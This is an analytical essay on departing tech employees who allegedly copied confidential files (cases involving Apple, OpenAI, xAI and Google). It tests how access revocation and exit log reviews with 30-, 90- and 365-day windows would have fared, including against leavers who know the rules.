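Revoking Liu's access would not have affected what Alyssa Peng allegedly passed to him during the 84 days she stayed at Apple after he left. On the evening of 26 January, four days after he left, another Apple employee messaged him about a shipping decision and mentioned a delay to something whose name OpenAI has redacted. Liu may already have known about the delay, and the employee seems to have wanted his help only with ordinary work. But closing Liu's accounts would not have stopped that conversation either.

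An exit review of Peng might have uncovered more than a review of Liu. Peng's last day was 16 April, so a 90-day search would have gone back to 16 January and covered the whole period since Liu left. A 30-day search would have gone back only to 17 March. Apple eventually found messages between them on company laptops, but its complaint does not say when. When someone leaves for a rival and a close colleague follows within months, the colleague's exit review should probably go back to the date of the first departure.

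### Searching further back

Extending the review from 30 days to 90 makes the most difference for Levandowski, because only the longer search reaches his main download.

This result depends on the date of that download, 11 December 2015, which comes from the indictment. Levandowski's guilty plea covered a different file. The download would fall outside a 90-day window only if it happened more than six weeks earlier than the indictment says. If it happened 17 days later, it would fall inside a 30-day window, and the longer search would have gained much less.

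Levandowski seems to have destroyed his disks of Google material around March 2016. If Google had found the download in early February, it could have demanded the disks while they still existed.

The length of the window makes no difference in Li's case, because the alleged copying took place three days before he resigned. Any review that xAI finished before 1 August could have found it while he was still an employee. xAI could have asked for his devices without the termination certificate, because the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined required him, on leaving, to let the company check his personal systems on reasonable request.

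The employee who returned to Apple had worked at OpenAI for only six months. A 365-day review would have covered his entire employment and required searching only about 180 days of logs. A full review takes fairly little work when someone has stayed briefly, so an employer could do one routinely for anyone who leaves within a year.

If OpenAI had found the files in June, it might also have been able to limit their spread. OpenAI says the man appears to have presented to senior Apple executives months before its October filing, but it is unclear whether that was before or after June. Apple told CNN that it would help deal with any OpenAI information on its systems, Egypt Independent reports. That help would have been more useful before any presentation. Apple also says it has found no evidence for the allegations, according to KSL's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased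 device*.

For Ding, even the 365-day review would have helped very little. It would have reached back to 26 December 2022 and covered 127 of the 346 days over which he uploaded the main series. Google found all of those uploads on or about 29 December 2023, so a review that began when he resigned could have found any of them three days earlier at most. Reviews of 30 or 90 days would have covered only the upload of 2 December, which Google already knew about.

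### The search Google could have made on 8 December

Google's best chance to find Ding's uploads earlier was on 8 December 2023, before he resigned, when its investigator interviewed him. A full search of his logs then would have revealed the main series of uploads 21 days sooner. The search seems to have been quick once Google did it. According to the indictment, Google heard about his Beijing pitch, suspended his access and found the old uploads all on about the same day.

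Even on 8 December, a search limited to recent activity would have missed the main series of files, because the last was 220 days old and the first was 566 days old. An exit review would not have started either, because Ding had just assured the investigator that he was staying. Google needed a rule that one confirmed transfer to a personal account triggers a search of the person's whole history.

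Ding had pasted the documents into Apple Notes and uploaded them as PDFs, and a reviewer would also have had to recognise them in that form. Google did recognise them later that month, so the change of format was a smaller obstacle than it sounds.

Finding the uploads 21 days earlier, on 8 December, might still not have prevented Ding from downloading the files to his own computer, which he did between 13 and 26 December. The FBI searched his home eight days after Google found the uploads, and his two personal accounts 15 days after. At the same pace, the searches would have taken place on 16 and 23 December, and Ding could have finished the download before either.

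The test is also least reliable here, because it assumes that Ding would have behaved the same way. He was in China on 8 December. If the investigator had confronted him with more than 1,000 files, he might have stayed there, and American prosecutors would probably have been unable to try him. Google would have done better to search first, keep the result from Ding and contact the FBI before interviewing him.

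### If leavers know the rules

Staff learn how their employer handles departures, and Apple alleges that OpenAI showed recruits its internal exit procedures. The first test left this out and kept everyone's behavior the same. In the second, each person knows the rules and may copy data earlier, hide their plans or leave without notice.

| Control | How an informed leaver could respond | What still works |
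|---|---|---|
| Access cut at notice | Copy the day before resigning | Blocks files created during the notice period |
| Complete revocation | Copy before the last day, or ask a colleague who stays | Blocks direct access to anything new |
| 30-day review | Copy more than a month ahead, or resign later | Catches people who decide late |
| 90-day review | Copy more than three months ahead, or resign later | Catches fewer planners than a year-long search, but more than a 30-day one |
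| 365-day review | Copy more than a year ahead, or resign later | Covers the whole employment of anyone who stayed less than a year |

Cutting access when an employee gives notice would have worked in only one case, and not even there if employees had known the rule. The employee who returned to Apple could have sent the files just before resigning instead of on the last day, unless the files did not exist yet. This may be too pessimistic, since many leavers plan badly, but the control would stop only those who were careless about a rule they knew.

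Complete revocation would have been harder to get around. Apple alleges that Liu downloaded material after 22 January to help Peng prepare for an OpenAI interview. If he had known that Apple would close all his access that day, he could have copied files beforehand, but he might not have known in January what she would need. Copying everything in advance also leaves more activity in the logs for an exit review to find.

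A longer look-back window forces an employee who plans around it to copy files earlier or resign later. Li resigned on 28 July 2025. To keep the alleged copying outside a 30-day window, he would have had to do it by 27 June, before the recruiting described in OpenAI's filings. He could instead have copied the files on 25 July and resigned on 25 August, but he was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August. A 90-day window would have meant copying by 28 April or waiting until 24 October to resign. With a 365-day window, he could have avoided the review only by limiting himself to material from his first five months at xAI, all of it at least a year old when he resigned.

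Levandowski had decided to leave by September 2015 at the latest, so he could have avoided a 90-day review by copying the server before 29 October and still resigned in January. Extending the search to 90 days would therefore not have helped if he knew the window. A 365-day review would have been harder to avoid, though perhaps not impossible, since he had allegedly had an outside lidar business since 2012.

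Ding's uploads were already too old for a 90-day search to find, whether or not he intended that. If he had delayed his resignation by four months, until 2 May 2024, the entire main series would also have fallen outside a 365-day window. The delay might have been inconvenient because he was running a start-up in China, but he had already held both roles for longer than that.

The 365-day result is strongest for the employee who returned to Apple. OpenAI suggested that he may have joined to steal the documents, The Straits Times reported. Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's information. Even if OpenAI is right and he began copying files in his first week, the search would have covered that copying, because he would have had to stay at OpenAI for more than a year afterward to escape it.

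Hiding a new job changes nothing in either test, because all these controls apply to every leaver, not only to those joining a rival.

When an employee leaves without notice, the employer still has the logs but can't question the person while they still work there. If Li had resigned and left on the same day, xAI could still have found the upload 14 days sooner, but it would have been dealing with a former employee. Recovering devices would also be harder. Apple alleges that employees who left recently have ignored its security staff's attempts to schedule exit reviews, so an employer should be able to block a missing laptop from accessing its servers without the former employee's help.

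None of these results holds if the person uses a channel that nobody logs. The length of the look-back window makes no difference if a departing employee photographs a screen, as Waymo says Levandowski did.

### The limits of five cases

All five cases became public because somebody noticed the copying, which probably makes prevention look weaker than it is. If an employer cut off someone's access when they gave notice and so stopped them from copying anything, there would be nothing to sue over and no case to include in the table. The same selection makes log reviews look more effective than they are, because investigators found digital traces in all five cases and a leaver who left none could not be in the sample.

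The five cases can show how a control fails, but they would be too few to estimate how often it fails even if they had been picked at random. If a control prevented all the copying in none of five random cases, it could still do so in up to about 45% of departures involving theft, because a control with that success rate would have about a 5% chance of no successes in five cases.

Much of the table also depends on disputed facts. Li denies wrongdoing, OpenAI and Liu deny Apple's allegations, and Apple disputes OpenAI's account of the employee who returned. Only Ding's theft convictions, which he is appealing, and Levandowski's guilty plea go beyond one side's claims. Those two cases do not show that a 90-day review works better than a 30-day one. The document in Levandowski's plea was 16 days old when he resigned, so either review would have covered it, and Google would have learned nothing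 new about Ding from either one.

A 90-day review found something new in three of the five cases, but this also assumes that the reviewer always recognises copying. A real reviewer with an 80% chance of recognising it in each case would have about a 51% chance of recognising it in all three. Li allegedly renamed and compressed his files, which would have made his copying harder to spot.

Discovering earlier that files were copied also helps less if the employer can't recover them. Li allegedly changed a password on the day xAI sent a letter demanding its files back, and he could have done the same if the letter had come earlier, on 29 July.
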